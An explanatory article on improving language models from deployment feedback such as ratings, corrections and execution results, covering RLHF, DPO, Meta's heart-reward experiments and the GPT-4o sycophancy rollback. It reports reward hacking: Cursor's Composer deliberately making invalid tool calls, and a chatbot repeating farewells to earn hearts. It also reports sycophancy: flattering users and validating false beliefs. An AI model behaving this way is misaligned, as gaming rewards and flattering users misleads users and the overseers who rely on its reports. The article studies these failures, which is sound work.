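# Learning from use: how user interactions and execution results after deployment improve language models

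## What a deployed model leaves behind, and how it can become training data

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training and usually leave unchanged after deployment. Learning from use means adjusting the weights again, based on what happens when people use the model. Deployment feedback is any record of that use that gives evidence about the quality of an output, such as a user's rating, complaint or rewritten draft, or an error returned when a computer runs the model's code.

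Developers train a model in stages before release. They first train it to predict a vast body of existing text, then train it on examples of requests with good answers. Next, people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its scores to train the first model further. This stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer, the result of the check can replace the score.

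Most of the people who compare answers are paid annotators, and they are expensive. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor that cost about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly deliveries, with more waste in the early batches than in the later ones. Annotators also judge answers to other people's questions and never have to use them. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, add that annotated data grows only as fast as the labelling budget. They also measured the variety of requests in three collections by taking 500 from each and computing the average distance between them. Data built from real ChatGPT conversations scored 0.865, against 0.751 for an older annotated collection and 0.848 for a newer one. Careful annotation therefore comes close on variety, but it cannot show whether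 an answer works when somebody tries it.

Prepared tasks have a similar gap. Composer, the coding model from the software company Cursor, learns mainly in simulated programming environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

### One request and its traces

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a script that removes duplicate rows from a customer list whose first line holds the column names. The assistant writes a short Python program and runs it. Python stops with an error because the program looked for a column called "id", which the file doesn't have. The assistant rewrites the program to compare whole rows, and this time it runs to the end. The user opens the result, sees that the column names are gone, and types "it dropped the header". Then she adds the missing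 line of code herself and clicks the thumbs-down. A week later the repaired script is still in the project folder.

The log of this session (one continuous piece of work, with all its messages and results) can hold the prompt, both versions of the script, the error, the complaint, the edit and the thumbs-down. If the product checks the folder again, the log also records that the script is still there. The prompt and the answers are not feedback, but the rest can't be interpreted without them. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) therefore stores conversations as triples: everything up to the request, the model's answer, and the user's next message. If the user leaves after an answer, that answer produces no triple.

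### Three ways to sort the traces

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose. In the example, only the thumbs-down qualifies. Implicit feedback is a judgement that somebody infers from what the user writes or does next, such as the edit, the kept script and the complaint. Researchers use the terms differently. Jin and colleagues count corrections as explicit and keep "implicit" for cues such as frustration, while Kleine Buening and colleagues count follow-up messages as implicit because they arrive without a label. For training, the important difference is whether the feedback has a label. Software can count a thumbs-down as it stands, but something has to recognise "it dropped the header" as a complaint and work out which version of the script it refers to.

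*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, a 2026 study of implicit feedback, cites earlier evidence that frequent requests for ratings make users less satisfied. This is one reason why, as the study recounts, search engines and recommender systems came to rely so heavily on implicit signals.

An evaluative signal measures how good an output was, usually as a single number, while a directive signal shows how the output should have been different. Some feedback falls in between. For an experiment on revising faulty answers in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model write three comments on each planted mistake: one that only called the answer wrong, one that named the problem, and one that explained how to fix it. The duplicate-rows session contains all three kinds of feedback, in the thumbs-down, the complaint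 and the edit.

Directive signals carry more information than evaluative ones but are less common. In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a training system for models that use tools, every scored step yields an evaluative number, but a directive hint comes only when the user's reply or the tool's output contains a usable correction, such as an error message that points to a particular line. A reply like "Thanks, looks good" or a passing test contains no correction.

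It also matters whether a person or a machine judged the output. An execution signal is what a computer returns when it runs the model's code or tool call, such as an exit code, an error or a test result. It is quick and doesn't depend on anyone's mood. But the second version of the script ended with an exit code that means success, even though the header was gone. Python had checked only whether the program could run to the end, and only the user knew what she wanted in the file.

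*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) draws a related distinction between "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an action, and human prejudgement, in which an expert rates the action before it has had any. Silver and Sutton object that a model trained on prejudgement cannot discover a better strategy if the rater fails to recognise it as better. Grounded rewards can also come from people, such as someone who reports whether a cake tasted good. By that standard, the user's comment "it dropped the header" is grounded because the user had opened the file, but a thumbs-down from someone who merely disliked the look of the code is not.

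| Signal | Kind | Coverage | Delay | Information carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | Explicit, evaluative, from a person | Answers that users choose to rate | Seconds to minutes | A single verdict, without the reason |
| "It dropped the header" | Implicit, directive, from a person | Answers that draw a reply | Until the next message | The fault, in words that need interpreting |
| The user's edit | Implicit, directive, from a person | Edits made where the product can observe them | Minutes to hours | The exact change, but not the motive |
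| Error message | Partly directive, from a machine | Runs that fail | Usually seconds | Where and how the program stopped |
| Exit code or test result | Evaluative, from a machine | Every run; tests only where somebody wrote them | Seconds to minutes | Pass or fail on whatever the check covers |
| Script still there next week | Implicit, evaluative, from a person | Files the product can still see | Days | A verdict on the script as repaired |

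By an old rule of thumb, the higher the quality of a human signal, the less of it there is. Interconnects' 2022 essay *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream* ranks paid testers' comments above ordinary use for quality and below it for quantity. Execution signals do not fit that ranking well, because they are both plentiful and exact, though only about things a computer can check.

### From a trace to a change in the weights

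Training treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the number assigned to an answer, and developers train the model to raise the average reward. A developer might give a script +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if it crashes. Most answers get no feedback, so developers often train a reward model on the answers that do and use it to predict rewards for the rest. These predictions can be wrong, and the policy will learn from the errors too.

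A policy gradient method samples answers, scores them, and makes each one more or less likely according to its reward. In symbols, it moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big],$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over answers that the policy itself produces, and $\nabla\log\pi$ is the change in the weights that would make a given answer more probable. In practice developers usually subtract a typical score first. Say the model writes four scripts and only one keeps the header, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The good script then counts as +0.75 and each of the others as −0.25, and the update pushes probability from the bad scripts to the good one.

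Because the average runs over the policy's own answers, the method needs on-policy data, meaning answers from the same version of the model that is about to change. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), who argue in *Position* for models that keep learning after release, point out that each update therefore makes the existing log a little stale. Cursor deals with this by releasing new checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) within hours. Lambert notes that with preference data, "on-policy" often means only that the answers came from the current family of models.

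Chasing reward alone can damage a model. Lambert calls it over-optimisation when a model learns so much from one reward that it gets worse at things outside the training data. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL term is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives high probability to answers that had low probability under the old one. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference is penalised.

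Preference optimisation does without a separate reward. It takes a pair of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one, $y^+$, more likely relative to the other, $y^-$. The user's edit supplies such a pair ready-made: her repaired script and the version she repaired. The common form, direct preference optimisation or DPO, raises the quantity

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

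in which $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Before training the bracket is zero and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the repaired script and halves that of the faulty one, then with $\beta=0.1$ the value rises to about 0.53. Jin and colleagues use this formula with one addition, a short description of the user's tastes as part of the input. The preferred answer need not be right, only better than its partner. If the user's repair left some other bug in place, DPO makes the bug more likely along with the header.

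Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, if the developer rewarded only a clean exit, a script that opened the file and did nothing else would earn the full reward. Cursor encountered reward hacking while training Composer. Its training pipeline originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so those calls could never earn a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues report that the model began making invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

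### Chatbots that learned from their own conversations

Researchers tried much of this on small chatbots before the present generation of models. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that estimated at each turn whether its partner was satisfied. If the estimate was above a threshold, the bot stored the partner's reply as an example to imitate. If it was below, the bot replied "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and stored the partner's answer as a different kind of example, in which the model had to predict the correction.

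The bots were tested on picking the right reply from 20 candidates. A bot trained on 20,000 exchanges between humans was right 30.3% of the time, and adding 60,000 imitated replies and 60,000 corrections raised this to 39.7%. For a bot that started with 131,000 human exchanges, the gain was much smaller, from 44.7% to 46.3%. Adding 20,000 corrections helped about as much as adding 60,000 imitated replies, probably because each correction answered a mistake the bot had made. Corrections collected from a freshly retrained bot helped slightly more, an early hint that on-policy data matters. Training the bot on its own apparently successful replies made it worse.

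This result is limited in two ways. The "users" were crowdworkers paid to chat, and imitating them worked because both speakers in small talk play the same role, so a good line for one is a good line for the other. A coding assistant that imitated its users would learn to write complaints such as "it dropped the header".

Meta then tried this with the public, putting the chatbot described in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) online partly to improve it from its conversations. The company planned to retrain the model in large batches rather than update it live. People who had agreed to share their data left 353,000 conversations and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. The successor, BlenderBot 3x, learned from an early portion of this data, about 227,000 conversations. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report that evaluators rated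 94.4% of its responses good, up from 85.3% for the original. About 30% of participants had held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages, so part of the work was to keep the model from learning from them. The reward model behind the improvement also used judgements from paid crowdworkers, so the nine-point gain did not come from user feedback alone.

### Why the idea came back

The best-known models of the next few years relied on paid annotation instead. By 2025 several researchers were arguing that this could not continue. Silver and Sutton argued that high-quality human data was running out and that further progress would have to come from experience. Their main example was AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by humans and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof is good evidence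 for learning from execution signals, but not for learning from users, who do not check every step.

Jin and colleagues extended the argument to users. They wrote that conversations had always contained corrections, but that these were hard to extract until modern language models could read them. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the point more concrete. A current model that is shown the complaint about the header can often repair its own answer. Models can therefore already use the information, and the open problem is making the improvement last beyond the conversation.

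Behdin and colleagues go further, arguing that a deployed system should never stop learning if it is too limited to behave perfectly and still receives a reward signal, because software libraries, users' habits and goals keep changing. They allow for exceptions, such as a program that has already solved checkers. But their argument assumes that a reward signal is available. For a coding assistant, that signal has to come from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, complaints and exit codes, and in the duplicate-rows session the exit code indicated success even though the script had lost the header.

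## Ratings and reactions: thumbs, hearts and the models trained to predict them

A rating button records a single bit. When the user in the duplicate-rows session clicks the thumbs-down, the system logs a 0 with the script and the conversation before it, but nothing about the missing header. The 0 is also ambiguous, because the button sits under one message but she may be judging the whole exchange, including the first script, which crashed.

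Most answers get no rating. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding chat. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues attribute this to people having little reason to interrupt their work to press a button. Scientists who used the research assistant Asta rated fewer than 2% of its reports, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). According to Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, most people who do rate are either very satisfied or very dissatisfied, so a plain average of their ratings can miss a system's real quality by 40 to 50 percentage points.

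### Choosing a signal

Meta has nevertheless trained a model on clicks of this kind. Its chatbot, Meta AI, lets people press and hold a message to attach a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) added those hearts to the annotators' judgements that normally guide training. They acknowledge that the search for a signal often begins with "vibes", and they wanted one that was common enough to train on, correlated with long-term satisfaction, and easy to read as positive or negative.

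To check the link with satisfaction, they tested whether new users' reactions on the first day predicted activity between the eighth and fourteenth days, controlling for factors such as how many prompts each person had sent. Users whose share of messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

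Odds are the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning, so an 8% rise in the odds takes someone with an even chance from 50% to about 52%. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so this is a small change for a large difference in behaviour. The rise also doesn't show that the answers behind the hearts brought anyone back, because a newcomer who arrives enthusiastic is likely both to press hearts and to return. Link clicks are another possible signal. On Asta, users who clicked a link in a report were more likely to return than users who gave a thumbs-up.

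### From hearts to a classifier

Han and colleagues then trained a classifier, called P[Love], to estimate the probability that an answer will get a heart. It is a small version of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, that outputs one score instead of text. Its input is up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message and the answer.

At the natural rate, a million examples would contain about 1,000 hearts, and a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting none. The team therefore oversampled answers with hearts until they made up 10% of the million. This gives the classifier much more to learn from, but it also inflates the scores. To turn a score $s$ back into a real probability $p$, one has to shrink the odds by the same factor by which the resampling raised them:

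$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{0.001/0.999}{0.1/0.9}\approx 0.009\times\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 on the rebalanced data, but the real odds are 0.009, so the real chance of a heart is about 0.9%. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a real chance of about 7.5%, and a score of 0.1 to the usual 0.1%.

The correction never changes which of two answers ranks higher, so it makes no difference when training only picks the best of several candidates. But it can change which of two models has the higher average. For example, if one model's answers all score 0.5 and another's score 0.9 half the time and 0.05 the other half, the second model has the lower average, 0.475, but after the correction it should receive about four times as many hearts.

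On 5,000 conversations from after the last training example, the classifier had an AUC of 0.85, meaning it would score a randomly chosen answer with a heart above a randomly chosen one without 85% of the time. Part of this result may come from recognising the kinds of conversation in which people press hearts, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same message.

### What a missing heart means

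The other 900,000 training examples carry the label 0, and all this establishes is that nobody pressed the heart. If people only give hearts to answers they like, then

$$P(\text{heart})=P(\text{user likes the answer})\times P(\text{user presses}\mid\text{likes}).$$

The share of users who give a heart to a response they like varies a great deal. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 90% of users like an answer about a bug, but only one in 2,000 of them gives it a heart, while 60% like a warm goodnight message and one in 200 of them gives it a heart. The heart rates are then 0.045% and 0.3%, so the goodnight message scores almost seven times as high although fewer people liked it. At Meta, hearts did cluster in personal writing, recommendations and emotional conversations.

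The same problem occurs with signals other than hearts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's work on AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The ratio of positive to negative labels differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a classifier could predict the labels well by detecting the use and ignoring the quality of the answer.

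One alternative is to learn only from attempts that users react to. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small models each night on the day's attempts, using a separate model to judge from simulated users' reactions which attempts had gone well. When a user left without comment, that model returned "unclear" and the attempt was not used for training. This avoids treating a satisfied user's silence as criticism, but it makes training depend entirely on the people who react.

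DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, which a rating button doesn't supply. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes two established methods that learn from separately rated answers instead. Both start from the score that DPO computes for each answer, $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which is positive when training has made the answer more likely. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) compares $\hat r$ with a reference point. It raises the scores of answers with a thumbs-up above that point and lowers the scores of answers with a thumbs-down below it. It also gives each group its own weight, which is useful when one is much larger. BCO (binary classifier optimisation) treats $\hat r$ as the score of a classifier that separates the two groups. Its loss is provably an upper bound on the DPO loss, so reducing it also limits the loss DPO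 would have had with paired answers.

Han and colleagues measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. They took a public set of annotators' comparisons, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and labelled each remaining answer 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these answers was 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer in new pairs than a model trained on whole pairs, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. The loss is probably larger with hearts, because most zeros then mark answers that users read and moved on from, whereas every 0 in this experiment marked an answer that an annotator had rejected.

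### Predicting the reaction to a new version

Despite these faults, the classifier predicted hearts well. Han and colleagues had ten successive versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the P[Love] scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts in A/B tests of each version.

With only ten points, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about 0.80 and 0.99 by the usual formula, though even the low end is high. The fixed prompts help because a version can't raise its average by attracting more conversations of the type that earns hearts. Han and colleagues got similar results for several other signals, but they warn that slow ones, such as whether users return, are much harder to predict.

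None of the ten versions had been trained to win hearts, however. The next experiment did exactly that.

### Training for hearts

Training started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that could already follow instructions. Three reward models scored its answers: P[Love], one trained on annotators' choices of the more helpful answer, and one trained on annotators' judgements of safety. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the Llama model wrote four answers, and training made the one that the reward model scored highest more likely, subject to a KL penalty. A run took about 10,000 steps and one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips.

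The team trained three versions, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for a "moderate" version and 0.3 for an "aggressive" one. They then randomly assigned each user to one version.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Live heart rate against baseline | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
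| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report a 4% loss of helpfulness for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the reward scale has no natural zero. The difference between two scores is more informative because, in a reward model of this type, it gives the odds that an annotator would prefer one answer to the other. The baseline's answer would beat the aggressive version's in roughly 56% of comparisons (a gap of 0.25) and the moderate version's in about 52% (a gap of 0.07).

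The 11.4% rate of safety violations was measured on prompts designed to provoke them, so it is not the rate in everyday use. Some loss of safety was predictable, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one. The team tried filtering such cases out of the classifier's training data, saw little improvement, and relied on the safety reward to counter the effect.

### How many prompts it takes to see a difference

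Hearts are so rare that even a very large A/B test can struggle to detect a change. With one million prompts per version and a base rate of 0.1%, the baseline collects 1,000 hearts. A 9.7% lift brings the moderate version to 1,097. Whether 97 extra hearts could be luck depends on the standard error of the difference between the two rates, $p_c$ for the baseline and $p_t$ for the new version, over $N$ prompts each:

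$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{N}+\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{N}}\approx 0.0000458,$$

or about 46 hearts per million prompts. The 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 90 hearts. The true gain could be anything from 7 hearts to 187, or from under 1% to nearly 19%. The probability of seeing a gap this large by chance, if the two versions were equally good, is about 3.4%. That is just inside the conventional limit of 5%, and a repeat of the test could easily fall outside it: if the true lift is 9.7%, a test of this size will miss it more than four times in ten.

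With 100,000 prompts per version, the heart counts would be 100 and about 110, with a standard error of 14.5 for the difference. The interval would run from a loss of 19% to a gain of 38%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. Even the aggressive version's 28% gain would narrowly miss significance at the 5% level. A company with a small product therefore can't learn much from comparing hearts this way.

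These calculations also slightly overstate the strength of the evidence, because Han and colleagues randomised users but counted every prompt as an independent trial. Hearts tend to cluster by user, so the totals vary more than the formula assumes. If this raised the variance by more than about 17%, the moderate version's gain would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The aggressive version's gain is secure, since the variance would have to be about nine times as large to change that result.

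### What the extra hearts were for

Answers changed most obviously in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The model also began to say goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people often press it as they leave. The aggressive version sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn, especially when the user had typed something unclear. Per 100,000 answers, it received about 28 more hearts than the baseline and used "bye" in about 2,080 more answers.

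The additional farewells probably explain little of the increase in hearts, though. If "bye" still doubled the chance of a heart, they would account for a rise of only about 2%, and the remaining 26 points must have come from elsewhere, most likely the warmer tone. "Bye" is a useful sign of reward hacking mainly because it is easy to count. A drift towards cheerfulness could also be reward hacking, but no simple search would find it.

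Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but the moderate one looks like a milder case. Its rate of "bye" nearly tripled, and it ended its answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. In one example, it replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day.

Part of the explanation may be that each reward had its own prompts. On the prompts for hearts, no other reward model scored whether a farewell made sense. As a remedy, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. They also concede that a model that keeps closing conversations may please users today but make them less likely to return. They chose hearts because hearts predicted return visits, but the results they give for the trained versions are heart rates, so it remains unclear whether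 the users came back.

### Ratings and correctness

P[Love] was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, which matters more outside casual chat. Han and colleagues concluded that it was likely to be useful only for tone and style. The problem may come from the hearts themselves. When the team read through examples, they found that the answers people rewarded as factual were ones that *seemed* correct.

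Several recent studies find the same gap between ratings and correctness. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), students working on physics problems rated the correctness of a language model's feedback on a five-point scale. Students who received correct feedback rated it 4.3 on average, and the nine who received incorrect feedback rated it 4.0. The difference was not statistically significant, though with so few students in the second group the test could have missed a real one. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with 78% of a model's wrong answers and 67% of its right ones. The experimenters deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so this reversal shouldn't be expected in general, but it shows that people who can't check a model's answers can approve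 of the wrong ones more often than the right ones.

Real ratings show the same pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude models. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average in conversations with signs that they had come to believe something false. They did so much less often when they had acted on the model's advice against their own values, and in those conversations they often expressed regret. Users thus rated the model lower for harm they had noticed. This does not prove that they preferred to be misled, because the ratings apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more truthful answer.

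Kongsilp's experiment distinguishes what users know from how well a classifier interprets their reactions. In one of its two settings, a simulated customer asked an agent to carry out a task, such as changing a record, but could see only the conversation, not the database. The customers often thanked the agent for work it had not done properly. The classifier interpreted the thanks correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures. Neither a better classifier nor a thumbs button would have solved this problem, because the customers did not know the agent had failed.

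### Ratings as a release check

Nie and colleagues also tried using predicted reactions as a reward, but decided against it. They trained models to predict several signals, including hearts, thumbs-up and whether the user would write again within ten minutes. Users often ignored a clarifying question and saved their thumbs-up for the final answer, so the predictor scored wordy answers above useful questions. People also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and compliments, which rewards flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of the same fault. The predictors also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns.

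They kept the thumbs-up predictor but gave it a smaller role. The system generates several answers to a real user's prompt and ranks them using both the predicted thumbs-up and the score from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences. The model is then trained to imitate the top-ranked answer. Meta's best-of-four procedure for hearts is similar, but it chooses the answer using only the predicted reaction.

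Annotators' preferences can also become a poor guide when a model is optimized for them. For the twelfth version of the characters model, a reward model trained on user traffic scored the new answers above the old ones 70.7% of the time, while a similar model trained on internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. Engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the A/B test. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

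A predicted rating can be a sound check on a release and still be a bad thing to train on. When developers change a model for other reasons, the changes are not particularly likely to produce answers that the heart classifier scores highly but users don't like, so the score remains a fair guide to how users will react. Training on the score pushes the model toward exactly those answers. Han and colleagues therefore propose holding back any version whose predicted heart rate falls, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

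A falling P[Love] score is a good reason to delay a release, but a rising one is a weak reason to approve it. The aggressive version had the highest score of the three, even though it kept saying goodbye. The classifier's prediction was correct, since users did press more hearts. The mistake was treating hearts as a measure of quality, and predicting them more accurately would not correct it.

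## When users' approval becomes the target: flattery, manipulation and planted feedback

The hearts experiment made Meta's chatbot less helpful and prone to saying "bye". Training on approval could do worse by teaching a model to flatter, mislead or manipulate the people who rate it. Users approve of answers that please them at the moment, so training on their approval makes pleasing answers more likely, even when those answers are false or harmful.

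The mildest result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them when the facts don't warrant it. The fact that people like flattery doesn't show that training on their ratings makes models flatter them more, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### Do users reward flattery?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version endorsed the user's conduct and the other did not. On seven-point scales, people who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and half a point lower on willingness to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Nobody could check who had been at fault in these conflicts, but the pattern was the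 same in a companion experiment with written disputes in which online readers had judged the narrator to be wrong.

Many people do not prefer an agreeable chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels. Asked which one they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, often because they felt it understood them best. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

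Existing preference data show a weaker preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in three public datasets validated the user. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to their own question, people preferred the more validating answer in 28% of cases and the less validating one in 20%. The rest were ties. The gap was about 11 points in a dataset where crowdworkers played the user, and under 2 points in one built from annotators in five countries. Much of this agreement was also deserved, since an answer should agree with a user who says something true.

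The collections differed most when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases the gap was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, while the annotators from five countries slightly preferred the less validating answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer a possible reason in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They conjecture that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. Users who click a thumbs button are always judging answers to their own prompts. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture, but the collections differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it.

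### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues also worked out when training on a reward makes a model more sycophantic. Under the KL-penalised objective from the first section, the ideal trained model multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. If every answer to a user's false claim either agrees with it or corrects it, the odds of agreement change as follows:

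$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{new}}(\text{correct})}=\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agree}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{correct}\big]}.$$

Suppose a user wrongly insists that a script keeps the header, and the model agrees 20% of the time. Agreement gets a reward of 1 and a correction gets 0.5. With $\beta=0.5$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e$, or about 2.7, so the model agrees 40% of the time. Halving $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the original, raises this to 65%. If the original model never agreed, training would not make it start, because its odds of agreement begin at zero.

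Training can make agreement more common even when its average reward is lower than that of corrections. Suppose corrections always earn 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and one in ten, an especially charming one, earns 3, for an average of 0.3. Training cuts agreement from 20% to 17% with $\beta=2$ but raises it to 58% with $\beta=0.5$, because the exponential then gives much more weight to the rare high score. A cautious trial run could therefore look reassuring even if a longer one would do damage.

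Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. When a reward model chose the best of several replies, giving it more replies to choose from made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. This supports the claim that rewarding agreement produces more of it, but on most questions the same reward models scored corrections higher.

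There is good evidence that most sycophancy does not come from training on approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of their training, using three measures of sycophancy. In all nine combinations of model and measure, the score before preference training was at least 92% of the score after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest increases came after preference training, when a stage that rewarded automatically checked answers rather than approval raised the rate at which OLMo 3 sided with users' stated opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

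These results make it hard to attribute sycophancy in general to training on approval. They are less informative about deployment feedback, because all three models were trained with fixed, published recipes, not on repeated rounds of ratings from their own users. They also fit the formula of Shapira and colleagues, in which training on approval amplifies whatever agreement the model already shows.

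### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that gave users' ratings a larger part in training. At the time, GPT-4o ran ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

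OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. For this update it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with changes to how it used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It did not name the ratings as the sole cause, and it reported no experiment that separates the effects of the changes. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said more simply that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

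Before release, the update generally did well in evaluations on prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no release test for it. It released the update because the users liked it, despite the testers' unease, and afterwards called this the wrong decision.

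OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings, so users' approval was hardly independent evidence that the update was good. Yet user feedback was also one of the signals that led OpenAI to begin withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

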